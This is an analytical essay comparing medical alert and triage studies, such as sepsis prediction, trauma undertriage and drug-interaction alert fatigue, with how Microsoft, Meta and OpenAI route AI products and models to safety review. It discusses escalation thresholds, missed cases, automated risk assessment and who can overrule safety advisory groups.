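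Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing the scores to clinicians. A cut-off of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of encounters. At Michigan, the original version had caught 33% of cases and flagged 18%. The studies used different patients and definitions, so the comparison is rough. Only 11% of the encounters flagged by the new version involved sepsis, mainly because only 2.9% of all encounters did. No cut-off raised this share, the positive predictive value, above 50%.

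The definition of a case also affected the result. The same encounters included 5,832 sepsis cases under one standard definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An AI review programme could get similarly inconsistent results if one year it defined high-risk cases as those its board stopped, and the next year as those that later caused complaints.

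The model was also less accurate for sicker patients. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients already have abnormal readings. Specialists who examine only the cases flagged by triage may have similar trouble telling them apart, because triage has already removed the cases that are easiest to rule out.

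Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, using a version of the sepsis model that had not been trained locally. When they counted each hospitalisation once, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed it hour by hour, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hourly area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, which is little better than chance. An early false alarm could suppress a useful warning nearer the onset of sepsis. Likewise, if an AI review programme exempted an approved use case for a year, a dangerous change during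 that year could escape triage.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Trauma care resembles AI deployment review more closely than bedside alarms do. Paramedics decide with incomplete information whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre, or whether a hospital should assemble its trauma team. Trauma teams are scarce, and calling one takes senior staff away from other patients.

*Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* gives the common definitions. Undertriage, the equivalent of a missed case, occurs when a severely injured patient does not get the trauma team. Overtriage, the equivalent of a needless escalation, occurs when the team treats someone who is not severely injured. "Severely injured" usually means an Injury Severity Score above 15, which doctors calculate once they know the injuries. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*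 points out that paramedics must decide in advance, while researchers judge the decision in hindsight. Calling the team may therefore have been reasonable at the time even if it proved unnecessary.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives the American College of Surgeons' benchmarks as 5% undertriage and up to 50% overtriage. If undertriage is a share of severely injured patients and overtriage a share of team call-outs, they correspond to a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of at least 50%. The College thus accepts many unnecessary call-outs to avoid missing badly injured patients, for whom a delay in specialist care can be fatal.

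### One emergency visit in three

Ordinary emergency departments sort a much wider range of patients. Most in the US use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse assigns each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared the assigned levels with the treatment and tests that patients later received. By this standard, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

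The 3.3% is not comparable with the surgeons' 5% target because it is a share of all visits, most of which were not critical. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses placed 65.9% in levels I or II and missed the other 34.1%. A review programme that reports missed cases as a share of all cases could mislead its managers in the same way, so any target for missed cases should be a share of high-risk cases.

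How far a patient was undertriaged also matters. Of the patients who needed the most urgent, life-saving interventions, 60.9% received too low a level. Most of these patients received level II, which would still have given them high priority, while 14.1% of the whole group received levels III to V. Similarly, in AI review, sending a dangerous proposal to specialists instead of the board is a smaller mistake than letting it launch without review.

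The comparison with later treatment has limits because a patient may deteriorate after a correct triage decision, and the records captured pain and confusion poorly. Still, undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and overtriage rates varied 2.5-fold. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients after adjustment for other characteristics.

Patient records already contained some information that could have helped. Patients taking insulin or a related diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of undertriage, and many later needed sugar by injection. Sax and colleagues suggest flagging such patients to nurses. A review programme could similarly use existing records to fill in parts of its intake form, such as which databases a system can reach, instead of relying on a hurried team to mention them.

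### Where the targets come from

The surgeons' targets reflect a professional body's judgement about which error is worse, and that judgement has changed. The College recommended overtriage of 30% to 50% in 2006 but lowered the range to 25% to 35% in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% undertriage, twice the American figure, and that there is no universal agreement on how much overtriage is acceptable.

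It is also unclear whether trauma targets suit other kinds of triage. *Implementation and performance of the South African Triage Scale* reports that a new emergency triage scale at a Nairobi hospital reduced overtriage from 70.9% to 62.3%. Undertriage went from 3.8% to 7.8%, which could be a real increase or due to chance. The paper questions whether the surgeons' targets apply to general emergency care. Sax and colleagues likewise want better evidence on how each error affects patients and resources before hospitals set benchmarks.

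### Whether trauma systems meet them

According to the Taipei paper, no inclusive trauma system keeps undertriage within the American or Dutch limit while also keeping overtriage acceptable. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which undertriage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and overtriage from 19% to 79%. Different definitions probably explain some of this spread. The same paper also cites a large evaluation of US field triage that found a sensitivity of 85.8%, or about 14% undertriage.

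Sometimes a written rule could meet the target, but staff don't follow it. At a Swiss trauma centre, undertriage was 20% and overtriage 76%. Had staff applied the criteria correctly, undertriage would have fallen to 4.6%, but overtriage would have risen to 86.6%. In practice, staff used a stricter threshold than the written one. A company that audits only its written triage rules could miss the same gap between rules and practice.

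The Swiss researchers also calculated the effect of changing one criterion at a time. One criterion called the team for patients who scored below 14 on a 15-point consciousness scale. Lowering that limit to 9 would have avoided 28 unnecessary call-outs but missed nine additional severely injured patients, or one for every three call-outs avoided. Dropping the criterion that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 unnecessary call-outs and missed eight such patients, or one for every 32. If missing a patient is as bad as 20 unnecessary call-outs, the hospital should drop the passenger criterion and keep the consciousness limit at 14. If it is as bad as 49, the hospital should keep both. The exact ratios are uncertain because each is based on only eight or nine missed patients, but a review board could use the same method to compare its own mandatory triggers.

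Improvements can also fade. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues studied 281,268 injured patients in a large regional trauma system in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (2026). New criteria coincided with an immediate 15.2% drop in the undertriage rate, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year for five years. At that pace, about 70% of the improvement would be gone by the end. A single check soon after the change would have missed most of this reversal.

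### Applying a 5% cap to AI use cases

A 5% cap on missed cases would require the invented company to catch 38 of its 40 high-risk cases a year. With a d′ of 2, it would need a cut-off of about 0.36 and would escalate roughly 750 cases, 95% of them needlessly, but the board can decide only 400. To meet the 5% cap and also ensure that half of the escalated cases were high-risk, triage would need a d′ of about 3.7, far above the accuracy of any tool for predicting human behaviour described so far. The 50% ceiling for overtriage is therefore unrealistic for a company with such a low base rate.

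The company could still follow the surgeons' order of priorities by capping missed cases first and then working out how many reviewers it needs. With two cut-offs, the board would receive the 65 highest-scoring cases and specialists would receive about 680 others. But if the specialists forwarded only 85% of the high-risk cases they received, the board would see about 35 of the 40 overall. The company would miss 12%, even though its first-stage triage met the 5% cap, so the cap needs to cover both stages.

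## Trials and before-and-after studies of changed alerts

Override records can't show whether doctors would pay more attention to serious alerts if the software showed fewer trivial ones. To find out, a hospital has to change its alerts and compare what happens with and without the change. The most reliable comparisons are randomised trials, in which chance decides which clinicians, patients or wards get the new alerts.

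### A block that delayed treatment

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing software that blocked most orders combining the two. A prescriber could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

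The block appeared 194 times. In 57.2% of those cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which the researchers counted as the desired response. In the comparison group, where 148 orders would have triggered the block, the rate of desired responses was 13.5%. The block's true effect may be somewhat smaller than this difference, because a clinician who got permission by phone had less reason to reorder on screen. The block became less effective after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end.

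The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be wrong. About six months in, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the block group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days.

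According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients was harmed. But even if such a delay had a 50% chance of injuring a patient, all four would escape injury one time in 16. Only 52 patients in the block group had triggered the block, so about one in 13 of them had treatment delayed or omitted. Strom and colleagues could not tell whether the block prevented enough bleeding to justify these delays and omissions, because they had not reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

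Strom told HCPLive that doctors should face such blocks only where no alternative exists, such as when someone prescribes isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A company that automatically blocks AI launches with a certain feature would need a quick way to grant exceptions. It should also track how long exceptions take, since a blocked system might detect fraud or fix a security flaw.

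### A kidney alert with no overall benefit

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no obvious symptoms, so doctors often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half of the patients, prescribers who opened the record saw a pop-up that reported the injury and offered a menu of tests. For the rest, the software logged the alert without showing it. Including these silent alerts, the software generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

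Clinicians responded to the pop-ups by doing slightly more. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the comparison group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%, respectively. But patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the comparison group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died (59 people), compared with 8.6% in the comparison group (33 people). The four teaching hospitals showed no such increase. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between the patients also reduced the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%. However, the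 8.6% death rate matched the rate at those hospitals before the trial, so the comparison group's death rate does not seem to have been unusually low. Wilson and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for further research.

Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts clinicians received explained the deaths in the trial. The trial is therefore a reason to test alerts for harm, but it isn't evidence that alert fatigue caused the deaths.

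Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. Results seem to depend on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Hospitals often improve care in other ways when they introduce an alert, so a before-and-after study can overstate the alert's effect.

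Alerts based on patients' laboratory results reduced inappropriate prescriptions in a randomised trial described in *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of warnings shown as pharmacies process prescriptions. With the alerts, 33% of the targeted prescriptions had an inappropriate dose or involved a drug the patient should have avoided, compared with 49% without them. These alerts may have worked better than the kidney pop-up because they pointed to a specific correction, whereas the pop-up flagged a problem and left the clinician to decide what to do.

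### Sepsis alerts switched on ward by ward

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested sepsis alerts in a stepped-wedge trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, software on all 45 wards first calculated the alerts without displaying them. Every two months, five more wards began to display them, in random order, until all the wards did. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A nurse and a physician then had to acknowledge it. Staff received training in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

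The results, published in print in 2025, cover about 60,000 patients. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alerts, compared with 3.1% without them. But after statistical adjustment, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death.

The two results differ partly because wards displayed the alerts mostly in the later months of the trial, during the COVID-19 pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Some adjustment was therefore necessary, but the whole benefit depends on that adjustment being correct. Sensible Medicine criticises the published article for never discussing that the raw figures showed no difference, and for concluding that screening reduced 90-day mortality without adding that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

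Seven earlier randomised trials of sepsis alerts, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total, gave a similar estimate of 16% lower odds of death. The uncertainty range was from 40% lower to 18% higher.

The Saudi alerts clearly changed treatment. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they could not. But patients on the alert wards had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. More treatment can cause harm, so a rise in responses to an alert doesn't prove that patients benefited.

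An AI review programme could copy the silent phase with little effort. It could run a new mandatory trigger for three months without acting on it, to learn how many cases the trigger would send to the board before the board had to review any.

### Fewer alerts in Dutch intensive care

The kidney and sepsis trials added a warning, whereas a stepped-wedge trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units came closer to testing the effect of removing unhelpful warnings. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug interactions that specialists considered high-risk in intensive care. In earlier records from 13 intensive care units, restricting the full list to clinically relevant interactions would have reduced the number flagged by 56%.

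After adjustment, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations with the tailored alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, adds that staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The trial is the best randomised evidence that a more selective set of alerts can improve care. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few well-chosen ones, so the 12% reduction reflects both removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

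All of these trials used fixed rules. A hospital could instead train a machine-learning model to suppress alerts that doctors would probably override. But prescribers wrongly overrode most of the high-priority alerts that Edrees and colleagues studied, so a model trained on such records would learn to hide the most important alerts. Similarly, triage software trained on a board's past approvals would learn to let through the kinds of dangerous cases the board had missed.

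### Three hospitals that cut their alerts

Three US hospitals made large cuts to their alerts and compared the periods before and after. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston turned off its least severe interaction alerts in March 2016. Boston Medical Center removed bedside-monitor alarms that required no response, first in a pilot by Whalen and colleagues on one cardiac unit and then across the hospital.

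| Hospital | Workload | Response to the remaining alerts | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayview** | Orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0% | Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% | Not measured |
| **Brigham** | Interaction alerts that interrupted clinicians fell by 50.5% | Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle tier | Not measured |
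| **Boston Medical Center** | Alarms fell by 60% across the hospital | Nurses reportedly responded quickly, but without a measured comparison | The hospital reported no safety incidents |

Bayview's acceptance rate nearly doubled, but prescribers may not have been paying more attention. The hospital could not separate severe alerts from intermediate ones in its records from before the change. Among orders that triggered a single alert, prescribers accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. If 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and prescribers already accepted 3.9% of those, they accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average to 3.9% even if prescribers behaved as before. An AI review board's figures can mislead in the same way after a company raises its threshold.

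The alerts that Bayview left unchanged provide a better test. Prescribers accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate prescriptions both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which reducing the number of alerts did not change the share accepted.

The Brigham's change is more informative because the hospital could compare the same severity tiers before and after. Clinicians accepted two to four more of every 100 remaining alerts, so reducing the number of alerts probably improved attention. But they still overrode about 87% of the most severe warnings.

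### Losing the hard stops at the Brigham

An earlier drop in acceptance was much larger. Until May 2015, the Brigham's outpatient clinics used the hospital's own record system, which had the same three tiers as the tiered hospital in Paterno's comparison, from hard stops to notes that didn't interrupt the clinician. The hospital then moved to Epic's system and a commercial list of interactions. It set up the new system so that every alert interrupted the clinician, who could override any of them without giving a reason. The tiers differed only in colour, icon and label.

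Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about two per 100 orders to 11. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100%, which the old software had enforced, to 8.4%. Acceptance of middle-tier alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

The commercial list included many more trivial interactions, which would lower the average acceptance rate even if clinicians behaved as before. But acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach medicine omeprazole, a middle-tier pair in both systems, it dropped from 29.6% to 8.9%. The old system blocked orders for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin together with the muscle relaxant tizanidine. Under the new system, clinicians could override the warning, and they heeded it only 21.6% of the time.

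The loss of the hard stops explains most of the fall in the top tier. The middle tier never had a hard stop, so its drop of 21.8 percentage points needs another explanation. The hospital later removed the lowest tier, which allows a rough estimate of how much of that drop came from the number of alerts. The removal reversed about 60% of the increase in interaction alerts, but acceptance recovered by only 2.3 points. If the effect were proportional, the extra interaction alerts would account for about a sixth of the original drop. Counting all medication alerts, including allergy and dose alerts, raises the estimate to about two-fifths, because the removal reversed only about a quarter of the increase in that total. Both estimates would be too low if clinicians had lost trust in the alerts and did not regain it when the number fell.

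The rest of the drop probably came from how the new system presented its alerts. The hospital's researchers thought the loss of clearly distinct tiers mattered most, partly because of Paterno's results. But two other features changed on the same day. The old system warned clinicians as soon as they selected a drug, while the new one waited until they signed the order, when they had already done most of the work. Clinicians could also sign several orders together and dismiss all the resulting alerts with one click. The data can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of losing the tiers. To do that, a randomised trial would have to vary them one at a time.

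The Pennsylvania trial doesn't fully isolate the effect of a hard stop either, because it compared an on-screen block with a phone call. Still, clinicians complied with the block far more often than they usually do with ordinary interruptive alerts. Hard stops therefore have the best evidence of changing behaviour, but also the clearest record of delaying treatment. The evidence on alert volume suggests a smaller benefit. The evidence for severity tiers comes from weaker comparisons, but tiers are less risky than a block because they leave the final decision to the clinician.

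The Brigham's experience suggests that how cases reach a review board could matter as much as how many do. A board that sees proposals only days before launch and approves a batch of them in a single vote recreates two of the conditions under which clinicians overrode nearly every alert. The board could instead see the riskiest proposals while the design is still easy to change, and record a separate decision on each.

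### Quieter monitors in Boston

Boston Medical Center first changed its alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit, where Fox News reported that the weekly average fell from 88,000 alarms to 10,000, or from roughly one every three minutes at each bed to one every 24 minutes. Besides removing alarms, the hospital introduced daily replacement of the electrodes that pick up the heart's signal and training that ended in an exam, according to ECRI, which evaluates health technology. It also let nurses adjust a patient's alarm limits without a doctor's order if a second nurse agreed. Any of these changes could have improved the response to the alarms that remained.

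During the expansion to 310 beds, staff noticed that a single episode of fast heartbeat could set off two crisis alarms, one for high heart rate and one for tachycardia, which means the same thing. The hospital downgraded the tachycardia alarm to the lowest level and kept a record of it for staff to review, which cut crisis alarms by 41%. Removing a duplicate is safer than raising a threshold because staff still receive a warning about the same episode. An AI review programme could likewise start by checking whether its privacy, security and legal triggers are sending the board the same proposal three times.

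### Why an uneventful year proves little

Boston Medical Center told ECRI that there had been no incident reports or emergency resuscitation calls in its medical and surgical monitoring units since the pilot. This is encouraging, but it is the hospital's own account, and a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare.

Bayview removed roughly 15,000 interaction alerts in five months, counting only orders that had triggered a single alert. If one in 5,000 of those alerts would have prevented a serious injury, removing them would have caused about three extra injuries on average, which the hospital could easily have overlooked among its other drug injuries. There would have been a 5% chance of no extra injuries.

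Randomised trials have the same difficulty. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of serious injuries from one to two per 1,000 patients. The total would be nearly eight times that of the kidney trial. The Saudi sepsis trial planned for 65,250 patients even though its outcome, death in hospital, was more common, affecting about 3% of patients.

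A company that raises its escalation threshold will have far fewer cases to learn from. In the example with 2,000 use cases a year, raising the cut-off from 1.0 to 1.5 doubles missed cases from six to 12. If each missed case has a 10% chance of causing visible harm within a year, the chance of a year with no visible harm falls from 53% to 28%. More than a quarter of companies that made this change would therefore see no visible harm in the first year, despite missing twice as many dangerous systems.

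## What AI companies' review programmes report

Hospitals could measure the effect of changing their alerts because their software logged each warning and what the clinician did next. Large AI companies could study their own reviews in the same way, but they mostly publish rules and totals. These still show which features of a product trigger closer review, who makes the final decision and how fast the number of cases can grow.

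### Microsoft's three criteria

Microsoft has two streams of review before release. One covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The other, the Sensitive Uses programme, covers AI systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could do particular kinds of harm. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives three criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough:

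- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction of someone's human rights

These triggers are mandatory, but someone still has to judge what counts as "consequential" or "significant". Microsoft's example for the first criterion is a system that prioritises access to healthcare services, so the outpatient chatbot that ranks patients by symptoms would almost certainly qualify.

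Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Its 2024 transparency report gave a total of more than 900 by the end of 2023, including 300 in that year. The difference implies about 550 cases between January 2024 and June 2025, or roughly 370 a year. The annual number has risen by about half in two and a half years, or 18% a year. If the invented company's cases grew at that rate, they would exceed its board's capacity at the middle cut-off within about a year.

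The growth may have come from more employees knowing about the programme or from the company interpreting its criteria more broadly, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's products have become more dangerous. Nearly 30% of the latest cases were custom systems for particular customers, and Microsoft has been investing in the staff who build those.

### Agents as a reason for review

More than 30% of the latest Sensitive Use cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. None of the three criteria mentions autonomy, but Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork because of its agentic capabilities, which include sending emails and scheduling meetings for its user.

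Autonomy doesn't always seem to trigger this review. Microsoft reports that 30% of the nearly 2,500 releases in its generative AI stream, or about 750, also involved agents. The Sensitive Uses programme had about 140 such cases. Unless one review often covered several releases, at least four in five agentic releases went without a Sensitive Use review. That may be sensible, since an agent that sorts a user's files is less worrying than one that can email customers. But Microsoft doesn't explain in its account of its release reviews how it decides which agentic releases need a Sensitive Use review.

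The Cowork team tested the agent's resistance to manipulation and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The team may have planned all these safeguards before the review began, so we can't tell from the case study whether the review changed anything.

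Microsoft also started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, such as AI that remembers earlier conversations. The programme partly addresses dangers that no intake question covers, because it assigns someone to look for them before the first product arrives.

### Routing by a few factual questions

In the same year, Microsoft changed how it sorts generative AI products. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the product a risk level and a list of requirements. Factual questions should leave an optimistic team less room for interpretation. "Can the system send a message without a person's approval?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is the system high-risk?", and a reviewer can check the answer by trying the product.

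Microsoft added quality checks to confirm that the software assigns suitable requirements, but does not report their results. The results would be valuable, particularly if they separated products that received too little scrutiny from those that received too much.

Microsoft is more open about a trade-off in one of its image generators than about its routing rules. Testers found that the generator could depict children when a prompt only implied them, such as a request for people on a trampoline. Microsoft made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted some extra false positives because of the potential harm to children. A similar explanation of the routing rules would show which mistakes they are meant to avoid.

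### Why 450 out of 2,500 is not an escalation rate

Microsoft appears to escalate between 15% and 18% of its cases, depending on how many of the 450 Sensitive Use cases are also among the 2,500. The share is 18% if all of them are, and 15% if none are, because the total is then 2,950. Cowork, a generative AI product, had a Sensitive Use review, so Microsoft may have counted it twice. Other Sensitive Use cases, such as cameras that analyse crowds, may not involve generative AI.

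It is also unclear what Microsoft counted. It variously describes the 2,500 as cases teams submitted for guidance, features or products it reviewed, and releases it assessed. A product that a team submitted and then abandoned would count as a case but perhaps not as a release.

A Sensitive Use review does not necessarily involve Microsoft's most senior reviewers. The company's Office of Responsible AI runs the programme. The Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings, and it would need to discuss more than 110 cases at each one to consider them all. Senior executives therefore probably decide much less than 15% of cases.

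### Meta's automated reviews

Meta reviews far more proposals, partly because its process covers privacy, safety and security in all its products, whether or not they use AI. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, puts the number at tens of thousands a year in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of these reviews, and a product team could not launch until risk assessors approved. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify the risks and set requirements. Before launching, the team would confirm that it had met those requirements. People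 would still review some projects, including those with new risks or where the product team asked for more feedback.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both can be true, because a sensitive area can contain many trivial changes. For example, a new icon in a teenager's account settings needs less attention than a new way for strangers to contact them. But it is difficult to tell such proposals apart reliably.

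In Protti's later account, AI does the first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential problems. Protti doesn't say how often an expert checks the first pass and how often it becomes the decision without any check.

### The case for automation

Protti argues that automation lets Meta apply its standards more consistently and find problems earlier, while a product is still in development. The previous process also wasted specialists' time, as they often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. Saving two hours on each of 20,000 reviews would free 40,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 25 full-time employees.

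Meta's tools can also scan proposals and look for gaps in the code. For example, they could detect that a product collects location data even if the team's form omits it.

Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. She added that people would have to check the automated systems. Meta said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assesses.

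### The objections of former staff

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger supported some automation but thought too much would inevitably make reviews worse.

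A former Meta executive, who spoke anonymously, said launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

These objections came as the new system was being introduced, so they are predictions, not evidence of its results. Krieger's point about incentives is still persuasive because, under the 2025 plan, product teams had a say in whether people would review their projects, and a team with a deadline has little reason to request a slower review. Protti does not say who now decides whether a project is novel enough for an expert.

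The accuracy of the sorting matters more than the 90% figure. Suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year, 2% of them high-risk, and sends the riskiest-looking 10% to people. With the invented company's d′ of 2, people would see about 296 of the 400 high-risk cases, and the other 104 would receive automated decisions. With a d′ of 3, only about 21 high-risk cases would be decided automatically, even though the system would still automate 90% of reviews. Meta's true base rate could be much lower, and an automated decision can still impose a useful safeguard.

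If the AI's first pass is nearly always right, errors will be rare, and the prevalence effect could lead the experts who check its work to miss a larger share of them.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

Frontier developers, which build the most advanced general-purpose models, also need rules for the models themselves. They can't foresee every use, so they base their thresholds on what a model can do.

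OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A clinic's badly designed chatbot could kill a patient even if its model were far below these thresholds, so they can't replace a review of individual uses.

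The review begins with automated tests whose pass marks OpenAI sets in advance. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it examines a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

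The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address, so the group may consider a model that reaches neither threshold. "Plausible" is deliberately broad, and the group settles doubtful cases. Smaller models derived from one that fell below High ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This spares the group from reviewing some near-duplicates, but it depends on someone noticing the exceptions.

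### Who can overrule the advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so that it can't "filibuster" a launch. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

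A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that one accountable person makes the decision, so it doesn't go unresolved when a committee can't agree. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and group members who disagree with the chief executive may worry that they won't be reappointed.

A company that assesses its review process should therefore include the last step, when the chief executive decides whether to follow the advisory group's advice. If the group recognised 95% of the models that ought not to launch, and the chief executive followed 90% of its warnings, they would stop only about 86% of those models unless the board of directors stepped in. It would be useful to publish how often the chief executive rejected the group's advice, even without details of each case.

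Other frontier developers have comparable rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists features that several policies share, including conditions for halting development and oversight from inside and outside the company. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, gave the final decision on a model's capability report to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before general release of a model that had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

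### When every new model crosses the line

Capability tests can be inconclusive, so a developer needs a rule for doubtful results. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule it out. It also treats test results as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards.

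This rule accepts unnecessary safeguards to avoid missing a danger. But a threshold stops being useful for sorting models once nearly every new one crosses it. Coulton (2025) noted in *OpenAI*, a short December report for Bloomberg Government, that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. If all new models get the High safeguards, the company needs another way to decide which of them deserve most of the experts' time.

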